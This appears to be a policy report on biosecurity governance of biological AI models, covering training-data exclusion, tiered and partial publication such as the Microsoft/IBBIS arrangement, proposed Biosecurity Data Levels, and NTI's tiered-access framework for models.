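Data exclusion gives a developer a third option besides full open release and hosted access. In the earlier invented example, full open release brought $300 million in benefits and $50 million in expected harm, and hosting preserved 90% of the benefits and removed 80% of the harm. Now suppose that a filtered open release preserves 97% of the benefits, because only a few researchers need the excluded material. To show when this option is attractive, the table gives the benefits minus the expected harm, with a second column for the case where the catastrophe is ten times as likely.

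| Option | Chance of catastrophe 1 in 100,000 | Chance of catastrophe 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Open release with all the data | $250 million | −$200 million |
| Open release, exclusion removes 60% of the risk | $271 million | $91 million |
| Open release, exclusion removes 20% of the risk | $251 million | −$109 million |
| Hosted access | $260 million | $170 million |

At the lower risk, open release is the best option if excluding hazardous data removes 60% of the danger. If it removes only 20%, open release is barely better than it would be with no exclusion, and worse than hosting. At the higher risk, hosting is better in both cases, and exclusion would have to remove about 76% of the danger for open release to match it. The more dangerous the model, the more effective exclusion has to be to make open release better than hosting.

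Any estimate of how much risk exclusion removes has to count people who would modify the model as well as those who would use it as published. A developer that tests only the published version will overestimate its safety. Exclusion is probably most effective against people who lack the skill or persistence to change a model, and less effective against a capable, well-funded group. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents and biological tools says that general-purpose AI may make filtered datasets a less dependable safeguard. The share of risk that exclusion removes could therefore shrink after release.

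Developers who publish a model's weights still have good reason to leave hazardous data out of its training. Doing so appears to hinder other research only slightly, and it makes the model less capable in the area of concern. It can also justify publication when the decision is close, provided the developer would consider the risk tolerable even if somebody restored the missing abilities. But excluding data does not alone make a model safe to publish if it would be too dangerous to publish with all its data.

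Excluding hazardous data prevents little harm if a comparable unfiltered model is already public. Only about six biological models in Epoch AI's database have filtered training data, so any one developer's exclusions have a limited effect until others do the same.

A developer that also wants to serve virologists could try a newer technique that Maiwald and colleagues describe. During training, the technique confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can remove that part for the public release and keep the complete model for trusted users, so one training run produces both versions. Researchers have developed the technique mainly on language models. The developer would also still have to protect the complete version and decide who may use it.

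Maiwald and colleagues also see a case for controlling the data. Their models had to be trained on examples from a viral family to predict its proteins well, and did not readily generalise from other families. If that holds for other designs, restricting access to a small amount of particularly sensitive data could limit what people can train any model to do, including models already public.

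## How journals handle work that cannot be published in full

The data-exclusion study withheld its models and data, so a scientist who wants to repeat the experiment has to rebuild much of it. When a paper is published with parts missing, somebody needs to hold those parts and decide who may see them, but usually nobody is assigned to do this.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on laboratory-modified H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out details of the methods and mutations because someone might misuse them. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the National Academies' record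 of a workshop on publishing computer-based biology, describes this recommendation.

Those details were also what other influenza researchers most needed. The recommendation therefore made sense only if people with a good reason to read the full text could get it, and no system for providing it existed. A panel convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 thought such a system might be useful in future but would be difficult to create quickly because national and international law was complex. The panel supported full publication, citing the research's value to public health.

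Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan scientist who sat on the advisory board, told the workshop that the journals, the authors and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not followed the board's first recommendation. The board changed its position and supported publication after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

The journals had no way to share the details only with vetted readers, so they could give them to everyone or to almost no one, and people who valued the research had good reason to prefer full publication. Partial publication needs an institution that can store the withheld material, check who is asking for it, be accountable for its decisions and operate for years. That institution has to exist before a dispute starts, because neither authors nor journals want to hold a finished paper while lawyers in several countries design it.

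### How *Science* came to publish a study in part

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper, supported by such an institution, on how companies that make DNA for customers check orders for dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that some screening software failed to flag, and that updating the software improved detection.

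The team treated the finding as a security flaw. Microsoft's account of the project, *When AI Meets Biology*, compares the finding to a newly discovered software vulnerability, which researchers keep confidential until a fix is in place. Work began in late 2023. The team told DNA companies worldwide about the flaw and the updates in about July 2024, posted a preprint (a public draft not yet peer reviewed) that December, and published the final paper in October 2025.

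Bruce Wittmann, the study's first author, recalled on a Microsoft podcast that the companies had patched the original flaw within a week or two and that the team had written a paper within a month. The team then spent another year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to release and how.

James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience and his co-authors consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full disclosure so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to keep the details from anyone who might misuse them. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that each reviewer's opinion reflected their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had an outsized influence because the authors kept removing information until everyone accepted the draft.

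*Science* rejected the cautious first submission because its description was too vague for others to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said that peer reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details, and that their request led the team to look for a new approach.

Tessa Alexanian, another author, said the team sorted the material by asking, for each item, what harm someone might do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk. This test of marginal risk let them restore a good deal of information they had left out of the preprint. The *Science* paper reports how the screening tools performed before and after the updates.

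### Who can see the rest

Alexanian works for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the nonprofit that controls access to the material the authors still withheld. That material is divided into three tiers: the lowest contains the altered protein sequences, the next combines the sequences with the screening results, and the highest contains the code. The authors judged that each higher tier would save more work for someone who meant harm.

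A researcher who wants any of the withheld material applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Applicants need a reason for wanting the material and a connection to a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS modelled the process on the checks that DNA companies run on their customers. Alexanian said the committee looks for grounds to refuse people but expects to approve most requests. Refused applicants get a list of reasons and can reply to them.

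Successful applicants receive the data only after signing an agreement that is tailored to the material they requested and includes non-disclosure terms. Under Microsoft's plan, IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft has funded an endowment meant to cover storage, distribution and administration permanently. It took the idea from a Stanford study of AI whose endowment is intended to last as long as the university.

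Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally accepted tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. The arrangement is a clear improvement on 2012 because scientists with a legitimate need now have somewhere to apply. How well it works will depend on how many people apply, how long they wait and how often the committee turns them down. Alexanian called the scheme a pilot and asked people who had tried and failed to get access to explain what went wrong.

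IBBIS, which controls access to the paper's data, isn't fully independent of the study. Microsoft's web page for the study, *Paraphrase Project*, lists Alexanian among the contributors, so a member of IBBIS's staff helped write the paper. Microsoft, which led the research, also pays for managing that access. People who know the material well are better placed to judge requests for it, but a scientist who wanted to challenge the study would have to apply to an organisation that had taken part in it. Written reasons for refusal give that scientist some protection, and a right of appeal to the journal would give more.

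IBBIS also depends on users keeping their promises after they receive the files. At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised this difficulty with tiered systems, saying that the provider loses control once anyone has access. He added that some products are hard to share in stages. The Microsoft team could separate its data from its code, but a complete biological design system may be useful only as a whole. A developer can avoid part of this problem by hosting the system, which IBBIS does not need to do for a set of files.

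The study was an unusually easy case in another respect, because the flaw had a fix that DNA companies had adopted before the team told the public. A developer who publishes a model with dangerous abilities usually has no comparable fix to wait for. The team also had to estimate the hazard without measuring it. As The Tech points out, nobody knows how many of the sequences would be toxic, because nobody had made them in a laboratory. Diggans told the workshop that such work is hard to review partly because researchers can't build a suspected weapon to find out whether their caution is justified.

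Few research groups could pay for an arrangement like this. Carter and Butchello describe a small international organisation, which they do not name, that was considering tiered access for similar material. It had already spent staff time on the plan and expected to spend more on checking each user. It might also have had to pay legal fees for the data agreements and for advice on export controls. The organisation wanted ready-made agreements and guidance on which level of access suits each level of risk. The Microsoft team hopes that others can follow its example and avoid most of the delay. Alexanian said that IBBIS was already discussing a similar process with other groups that hold sensitive data.

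### Rules that require openness

A laboratory that can restrict access securely may still have trouble publishing. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that built an AI model of how epidemics would spread through the country. Other groups had published epidemic models openly, but this one included detailed information about American geography and population, which the laboratory considered a particular biosecurity risk. The government sponsor told the laboratory to restrict the model, and the researchers said the decision would have been much harder without that instruction.

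Only federal agencies can use the model's results. An agency asks about a scenario, the laboratory runs the model, and its staff explain the findings in a series of briefings. The arrangement is secure, and the laboratory had the money and staff to run it, although the heavy computation limits how many requests it can handle. The main difficulty was publication, because the researchers found very few journals that will publish a model's results without requiring the authors to open the model. They thought a shared system for managed access could help if journals took part in designing it.

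This case differs from that of a protein or DNA model because the sensitive information is about a country and its people. But the publishing rule is the same, and a university group would have more to lose from it than the national laboratory, whose sponsor wanted the work regardless of where it appeared. Academic scientists depend on publications for jobs and grants, so a rule that makes restricted work hard to publish gives them a reason to release everything.

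Openness is already the norm in computational research. Feilim Mac Gabhann of the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* told the National Academies workshop that 98% of studies in scientific journals share their code. Judging by Epoch AI's database, the share is probably much lower for biological AI models, but an author who wants to withhold code from a journal is still asking for an exception.

Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, described three kinds of exception at the same workshop, held in April 2025:

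| Reason for withholding | How journals usually respond |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | They often reject the reason; even where they let authors protect the code, they generally expect the data |
| Privacy, including the locations of endangered species | Authors may have to anonymise the data or remove locations |
| Biosecurity | Editors decide case by case and consult several experts when a case is borderline |

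Journals don't always follow the rule on intellectual property. *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without its code, despite a policy that ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* quotes in criticising the decision. On biosecurity, Vinson said that journals "don't really have a good general solution". Six months later, *Science* published the Microsoft study, and Microsoft credited Vinson among the editors who had made this possible. That solution covered one paper and involved a willing nonprofit organisation and a rich sponsor.

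Some scientists worry that exceptions of this kind will spread. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, call for DNA companies to screen and record every sequence they make. They argue that this stronger security need not interfere with open communication, and that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage researchers from using biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods. The concern is reasonable, particularly since journals are sceptical of commercial reasons for secrecy, so a developer might give a biosecurity reason instead. But the Microsoft study found a weakness in the kind of screening Baker and Church want to rely on, and the team had grounds to withhold some details. An outside committee can help separate real hazards from excuses if it can see the material and has no stake in keeping it secret.

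Sharing data under restrictions can also count as sharing. NIH controls access to some human genetic data to protect the people it came from. Under its *Data Use Certification Agreement*, a committee must approve each request, and both the researcher and their institution must accept the terms. Researchers may use the data only in ways that fit the participants' consent. Consent forms give the committee limits to apply, but biosecurity has no equally clear standard because experts still disagree about which biological data or models are dangerous enough to restrict.

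Funders' rules matter as much as journals' rules, because an author could comply with a journal's policy and still break the terms of a grant. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that managed access would work only if it fitted the policies of both journals and funders. She said it would also be expensive, and government funders would have to help because independent academics and small start-ups could not pay for it. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals create or support access platforms for the tools and data they publish.

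### What reviewers can check

One objection to partial publication is that reviewers can't check the withheld material. For example, the version of the Microsoft study that satisfied the most cautious advisers gave *Science* too little information to evaluate it. Missing detail can also make a paper less persuasive. Alexanian said that signatories of a set of voluntary commitments on responsible protein design found even the preprint more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, which often contained little data.

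But journals can give reviewers material that readers don't receive. Editors know who the reviewers are and can require confidentiality. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted managed-access platforms to give peer reviewers access to a model's full code, data and weights when necessary. This would answer the objection for the review itself, provided the reviewers had the time and skill to use the material.

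Managed access would do less for scrutiny after publication. Reviewers miss errors that later readers find, and fewer people will look at data if they have to apply for it. The *Science* arrangement lets other scientists repeat the work, but only if they identify themselves, wait for a decision and accept non-disclosure terms. Those terms might make it difficult to publish evidence of a mistake. Such agreements should therefore include a way for users to report a failed replication.

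The loss is smaller when a developer wants to show that a new modelling technique works, because this can often be done with harmless proteins. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop that the company demonstrates its models' abilities on peaceful stand-in tasks. A claim that something is dangerous is harder to check in public, because the best evidence for it may be the material the authors want to withhold.

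### Screening before publication

A few publishers and repositories screen submissions for hazardous material before releasing them. After the influenza dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine papers submitted to its journals that raise dual-use concerns. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. The absence of rejections could mean that seriously hazardous papers are rare, that authors send them elsewhere, or that the committee is lenient.

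The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv also screen submissions, and review them more closely as the apparent risk rises. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said the servers needed more resources and a better way to know what to worry about. At Dryad, a repository for research data, human curators check every submission for sensitive material. If they decline to publish a dataset, they direct its authors to repositories with controlled access.

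Checks before publication matter more as publication speeds up. In the traditional process, a journal can ask for changes before most people have seen a paper. But authors can now post a preprint and release the model together, months before peer review. A journal that then rejects the paper because it considers the model too risky can't recall the weights.

Editors have also lost a reference point, because the US government has rescinded its May 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Vinson used these categories to describe the biosecurity exception. Some workshop participants still thought the policy was a useful starting point, but they doubted that rules written for laboratory experiments would suit computational work. A single model or dataset may look harmless and become dangerous only when combined with others.

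Several participants wanted reviews to begin much earlier, when researchers apply for funding or plan a project. Imperiale said that publication was "way too late" to stop hazardous work, and that most reviewers at that stage don't know what the concerns are. An author can also take a rejected paper to another journal. But early in a project, neither funders nor researchers can always predict what a model will be able to do. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, said that funders understand the work less well than the researchers doing it. In Imperiale's experience, those researchers often overlook the risks.

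Journals have no influence over developers who don't want to publish in them. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many people who build these tools don't care about formal publication and just post their models and results online. A company may need a journal even less, and can release a model on its own terms or keep it private.

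## Restricting access to biological training data

Some biosecurity researchers want controls at a much earlier stage than publication, on the data that developers need to train a model.

### The argument for controlling data

Training a biological AI model takes code, computing power and data. Much of the code is public, and anyone with enough money can rent the computing power, but new experimental data are harder to obtain because somebody has to produce them in a laboratory. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University made this argument in *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Pannu said the most informative data, which record what genes and proteins do, are a useful choke point because producing them is expensive and requires expertise.

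A model can achieve a lot with a modest amount of good data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the example of AlphaFold, which learned from about 150,000 protein structures and could then predict hundreds of millions. But well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a National Academies report.

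Controlling data could also interfere less with open science than controlling models would. Academics constantly adapt one another's open models, and Pannu thinks restricting the models would be nearly impossible. If people could not easily get the data that would give an open model dangerous abilities, its developer would have less reason to withhold the weights, and individual developers could rely more on excluding that data from training. The AI Security Institute found that protein models did not readily generalise to viral families missing from their training data, which supports the argument, although the finding comes from one type of model.

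Good biological data may not stay scarce. Pannu expects robotic laboratories to generate biological data much more systematically, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly train on synthetic data generated by other models. If good data become cheap to produce, controlling access to existing collections will achieve less. But a government that wants controls would find them easier to introduce before large amounts of new data appear.

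### The Biosecurity Data Level proposal

In a February 2026 article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed sorting data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The article's twelve authors include Pannu and Michael Imperiale, who sat on the US advisory board during the dispute over the bird flu papers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls and the institutions in more detail.

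The proposal followed a conference on the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that they endorsed the framework itself, but the detailed paper mentions only their support for data controls in general.

A dataset's level depends on how much it is expected to add to a model's most dangerous abilities. Each level adds controls to those of the previous level.

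| Level | Who may use the data | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anyone | Nothing, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Registered users | Records who takes what, limits the rate of downloads, watches for unusual activity and logs each user's purpose |
| BDL-2 | Users with a verified identity and institution | Also requires a physical security key and marks the data so that it can trace leaks |
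| BDL-3 | Users with approval for a particular project | Also keeps the data in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Approved users who pass further screening in advance | Also applies the strictest identity checks; the government reviews results and strictly controls any models trained on the data |

The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are separate, so a dataset from a high-security laboratory does not automatically get a high BDL.

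Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top two levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories, or fewer. Nobody tracks such datasets, so the guess can't be checked, and private companies' work is the hardest to see. If the guess is right, most biologists would never have to apply for access to data. But the controls could cover much of the data needed by the few who work on the restricted pathogens.

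Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. A project's lead scientist would propose a classification level for the data before collecting it, ideally using a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review the proposed level by a guaranteed deadline. The Board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment, and scientists could appeal to a separate body.

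These arrangements respond to weaknesses in older research rules. NIH, which has administered many of those rules, is also the world's largest funder of basic research, so it oversees scientists whose work it pays for. Several of its rules apply only to institutions that accept its grants. The Board would be independent of funders, and its rules would also cover private companies.

The proposal applies only to newly created data because restricting a public dataset would not remove the copies people already have. US law has also left such information largely open. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a policy memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, points out that the federal programme for the most tightly regulated pathogens controls who may possess them, but many of their genetic sequences are publicly available. The proposal would do nothing about abilities that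 models can already learn from public data, so its value depends on how much more dangerous future data turn out to be.

### Two datasets, from deposit to use

Suppose a university group plans to measure how mutations affect a soil bacterium's enzyme, which might help break down plastic. The lead scientist answers the Board's questions and finds that the data belong in BDL-0. The group posts its results in a public repository. A student in another country downloads them the same day without giving a name, trains a model on them and publishes the weights.

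A second group plans to study a virus to design better vaccines, and the Board's rules place the results in BDL-3. The university's committee confirms the level before the experiments begin. When the group finishes, it deposits the data in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved users analyse data without downloading them.

To train a model on these data, a vaccine researcher elsewhere applies with proof of identity, an institutional affiliation and a project description, and signs an agreement once the host approves the request. The researcher then logs in with a security key and sends code to the secure system, which runs it on the data. After checking the results, staff may release statistics and vetted findings, but Bloomfield and colleagues would not let users take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous material. Pannu said that anyone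 who shares such a model would have to do so securely, or the data controls would have achieved little.

Secure environments of this kind already work for medical research. Scientists use OpenSAFELY, for example, to analyse patient records in England by sending in code without seeing the records. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the approach working for large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees helping to cover its running costs.

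Supporters of data controls disagree about who should run them. Pannu prefers universities or large research collaborations working to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with environments that governments built. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a central federal office to store biological data and manage access to it. Judd suggests that each agency keep its own data and that researchers search all of it through a shared interface. This would avoid moving the data to one place, though Judd warns that linking it without tiered controls would still give attackers a single target.

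The second group might also get less credit for its work. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Stephen Turner, an academic who sits on promotion committees, doubts that most committees would value a managed-access model as highly as an openly released one. Committees could also value restricted datasets less, which would give scientists a reason to argue for a lower level.

### Precedents

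NIH's controls on human genetic data are one precedent. Its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) sorts data by sensitivity, and researchers can use the most sensitive data only on cloud systems. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider dbGaP a good model for biosecurity.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH's access committees can take months to consider a request, and that scientists have complained of decisions that seemed arbitrary, obscure, or aimed at research the committee disliked. Refused applicants find it difficult or impossible to appeal. The complaints do not show how often committees treat people unfairly, but these problems are why the BDL proposal includes deadlines and an independent appeal.

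A newer NIH programme, All of Us, has enrolled more than 750,000 people. According to Judd, researchers who want individual-level data in its Controlled Tier must take ethics training, sign an agreement and have their institution verified. They then work on a cloud platform and cannot download the data.

UK Biobank holds genetic data, health records, body measurements and scans from 500,000 volunteers. Judd reports that researchers worldwide have used it to produce more than 18,000 peer-reviewed publications. A large, well-organised collection can evidently attract heavy use even when researchers have to apply for access, although the publication count leaves out projects that researchers abandoned or never proposed. UK Biobank has also faced criticism for giving too many people access. In 2023 the *Guardian* reported that it had shared data with insurance companies despite an earlier pledge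 not to. UK Biobank maintained that the data it gave approved researchers was for health research and had identifying details removed.

GISAID is closer in subject because it holds genetic sequences from pathogens, including influenza viruses and the coronavirus that causes COVID-19. It launched in 2008, after Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in protest that companies could use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Users have to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and agree not to pass it on. Laboratories deposited millions of coronavirus genomes on these terms, so registration does not necessarily prevent sharing on a huge scale.

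But GISAID adopted its rules to reassure the countries and laboratories that contribute data, so it offers little evidence about whether checks on users prevent misuse. Its power to exclude people has also caused disputes. In March 2023 it suspended several scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. GISAID accused them of breaking its terms, which they denied. Because GISAID both writes the rules and decides who broke them, an outside appeal matters as much there as it does at NIH.

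All these systems protect patients or contributors. A biosecurity committee would have the harder task of judging what a stranger might do with a model that does not exist yet.

### Outbreaks

Controls on pathogen data could delay the response to a new disease. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, Turner (2026) supports their framework but thinks this exception would be hardest to apply in the early months of a pandemic, when it would matter most.

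Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. Turner thinks the BDL system might have restricted much of this early research. Before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, a panel would have had to decide whether to lift the controls.

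Pannu's account of the same months suggests that an exception limited to the new pathogen would also be too narrow, because it would leave older work on related pathogens restricted. Vaccine designers knew which protein to target because other scientists had spent years studying a related virus from an earlier outbreak. Pannu also said that designing the vaccine was quick compared with testing and distributing it, so a delay of a few days would have added little to the total time, though a delay of several weeks would have been more serious.

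Governments could solve much of this problem in advance by approving vaccine researchers before an outbreak and by lifting controls automatically when a health agency reports a new disease. The panel would then decide whether to restore the controls. Neither measure would help scientists who had never needed restricted data before, and many people join a new field during a pandemic.

### Unequal access

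A scientist at a well-known university can pass checks on identity and affiliation more easily than one at a small company or little-known institute. Bloomfield and colleagues respond by proposing deadlines, appeals and a publicly funded platform. These would reduce delay and expense, but an independent researcher would still have to prove their legitimacy without an institution to vouch for them.

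Multiple access systems would add to the burden. Judd describes a researcher studying microbial diversity who already has to use ten or more databases, each with its own approval process and timetable. A single credential for all of them would save time, and both Judd and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want something like this. But one wrongful refusal could then shut a scientist out of every collection.

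Scientists abroad could have more trouble getting data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that the US government review foreign access to high-risk biological datasets and consider export controls on some of them. Access would then depend on nationality as well as purpose, so a vaccine laboratory with good reasons for wanting the data could be refused because of the country it is in.

### Data held in other countries

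A US rule would not bind laboratories in other countries, and one open copy on a foreign server would defeat it. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They expect countries to agree because none benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities. Pannu added that China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic, and that a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state because it would threaten its own population.

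Recent diplomacy suggests that agreement will be slow. WHO members are negotiating a system under which countries would share pathogens and their genetic data in return for benefits such as vaccines. In September 2026, Patnaik (2026), in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, described national control of that information as the central issue in the system's design. Meanwhile, the United States has made its own agreements with several African countries, and Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, compiled their terms on sharing specimens and biological data.

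These negotiations concern who benefits from pathogen data, and a country that sees its data as something to bargain with may resist international rules on who can use it. Rivalry between the US and China is another obstacle. In January 2025 the US government restricted exports of some advanced laboratory instruments. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say it did so to limit the data that adversaries could generate, and China could reasonably suspect that a proposal for shared data controls had the same aim.

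Controls in one country could still be useful if its laboratories produce much of the most sensitive data. They would affect individuals and small groups, the actors Pannu worries about most, more than a well-funded foreign programme.

### Drawing the boundaries

The framework assumes that a model's abilities depend closely on the kind of data it is trained on. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions without the specialised data that the higher levels would cover. If models can learn dangerous abilities from large amounts of ordinary data, the levels would need revision. The researchers describe the current boundaries as hypotheses and call for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect.

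The proposal's definitions of the restricted levels also use the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which existing US policy uses to ask scientists whether an experiment will have a dangerous result. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise that policy because people interpret such a vague standard differently. They intend the Board to replace the phrase in their own definitions with objective rules about the pathogens, the measurements and the quantity of data. Until those rules exist, it is hard to say how many scientists the scheme would affect or whether two committees would classify the same dataset alike.

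Labels on individual datasets can also miss risks that arise when datasets are combined. Judd warns that records that pose little risk separately may reveal something hazardous together. A host can watch for unusual combinations within its own system, but it cannot see what users do with open data elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues add that monitoring tools may flag legitimate work because they lack good records of normal behaviour to compare it against.

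A narrow definition would be cheaper and easier to apply, but it would miss more of the data that poses a risk. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to start narrow. This is sensible while the evidence is limited, because committees that restricted harmless data would quickly lose the cooperation of the scientists they rely on.

### What governments had adopted by late 2026

In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the United States had no federal framework for assessing the dual-use risks of biological training data. They recommended that NIH extend dbGaP's access tiers to more of the biological data used in AI, and that federal agencies jointly develop standards for classifying datasets by risk and controlling access to them. Bloomfield and colleagues would also accept NIH issuing a first version of the rules if Congress is slow, as it did with the early safety guidelines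 for genetic engineering.

Congress has paid more attention to making data easier to use. In June 2026, members of both parties introduced the Web of Biological Data Act, which would create a central resource for biological data under the Department of Energy. The congressional commission on biotechnology, which backs the bill, presents it as a way to give US researchers streamlined access (NSCEB, *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource*, 2026). The department would have a year to send Congress a plan, according to the commission's fact sheet (NSCEB, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026*, 2026). The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists the bill's introduction as the only action in the House (AIP, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026*, 2026).

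A second bill would set common standards for biological data to make the data easier for AI developers to use. ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership* quotes one sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, who warned that the country risks falling behind China without such standards. A central resource with consistent labels would make tiered controls much easier to add, but without those controls it would also make sensitive data easier to find.

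Without a national system, laboratories have to make their own arrangements, as the Microsoft team did with IBBIS. Pannu believes that the few laboratories producing the most sensitive data probably already restrict access to that data informally, each in its own way.

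## Tiered access to specialised biological models

Controls on data apply before training, but developers must still decide who may use the finished model and in what form. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published a framework for this decision by Carter and Butchello, who drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. The framework sets the conditions of access according to the model's risk and whether users receive the full model or only hosted access. It is voluntary, and in September 2026 NTI still described it as "proposed".

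### Four risk levels and two forms of access

| Risk level | Who may receive the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

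The full model means the code, training data and weights. From level 2 upwards, a developer who hosts a model can use the checks that would apply to downloads of a model one level lower. These checks can be lighter because a host can watch for unusual use and ask heavy users for more information. But a host that opens a level 2 model to everyone and never looks at the logs has removed the identity checks and replaced them with very little.

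A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that hosting combined with basic user checks would also help keep out bots and general-purpose AI models. That benefit begins at level 3, because hosted tools at levels 1 and 2 have no such checks.

Licences also become stricter as the risk rises. At level 1, an open-source licence lets people share the model freely. At level 2, recipients may share it only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not share it at all. For the riskier models, Carter and Butchello suggest asking users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or keeping the weights in a protected computing environment.

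Even at level 4, some outsiders may receive the weights. The framework has no level for a model that should never leave its developer's control.

### How a developer chooses the level

A full assessment would cover what a tool can do and how likely someone is to succeed in causing harm with it. Assessors would need to understand how weapons programmes work, what other resources attackers might have, and what might motivate them. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers have neither this expertise nor the money to pay for it.

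They therefore offer a shorter method. A developer compares the tool with a list of possible misuses for eight types of biological tool, adapted from the Global Risk Index. The developer then considers three features that could justify a higher level:

- The developer trained or tested the model on new experimental data instead of public data.
- The model can produce working designs that are very different from anything known.
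- The model works across many kinds of organism.

Carter and Butchello give an example for each level. A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules belongs at level 1. A broad model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory belongs at level 2. A model that redesigns one virus widely used in gene therapy, and is unlikely to work on other viruses, belongs at level 3. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data belongs at level 4.

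The method leaves a lot to judgment. The level 2 example works across many kinds of organism, which can justify a higher level, so another developer could reasonably put the same model at level 3. Developers also grade their own models, and a lower level means less work and more users. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at the Belfer Center criticise AI companies' voluntary safety policies on similar grounds, because the companies evaluate their own compliance and nobody outside validates the result.

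More precise definitions and better tests would improve tiered access. In February 2026, Yassif wrote that NTI would next establish clearly defined risk tiers. That summer, NTI and Concordia AI launched a working group to improve tests of biological capabilities, with experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. RAND's planned observatory could provide independent ratings, but developers would see only the public summaries.

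### Checks on users

The framework's checks accumulate, so a user who needs a specific project must also pass the checks on identity and affiliation.

| Type of user | Checks added at this stage |
|---|---|
| Anyone | None |
| Identifiable and legitimate | An automated check of an email address or phone number; evidence of a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools |
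| With a reason to use the tool | A call or government identification; evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications or a relevant employer; a training module, if one is available |
| With a specific project | Grant documents, evidence of institutional support or oversight, or contact with a colleague who knows the plans |

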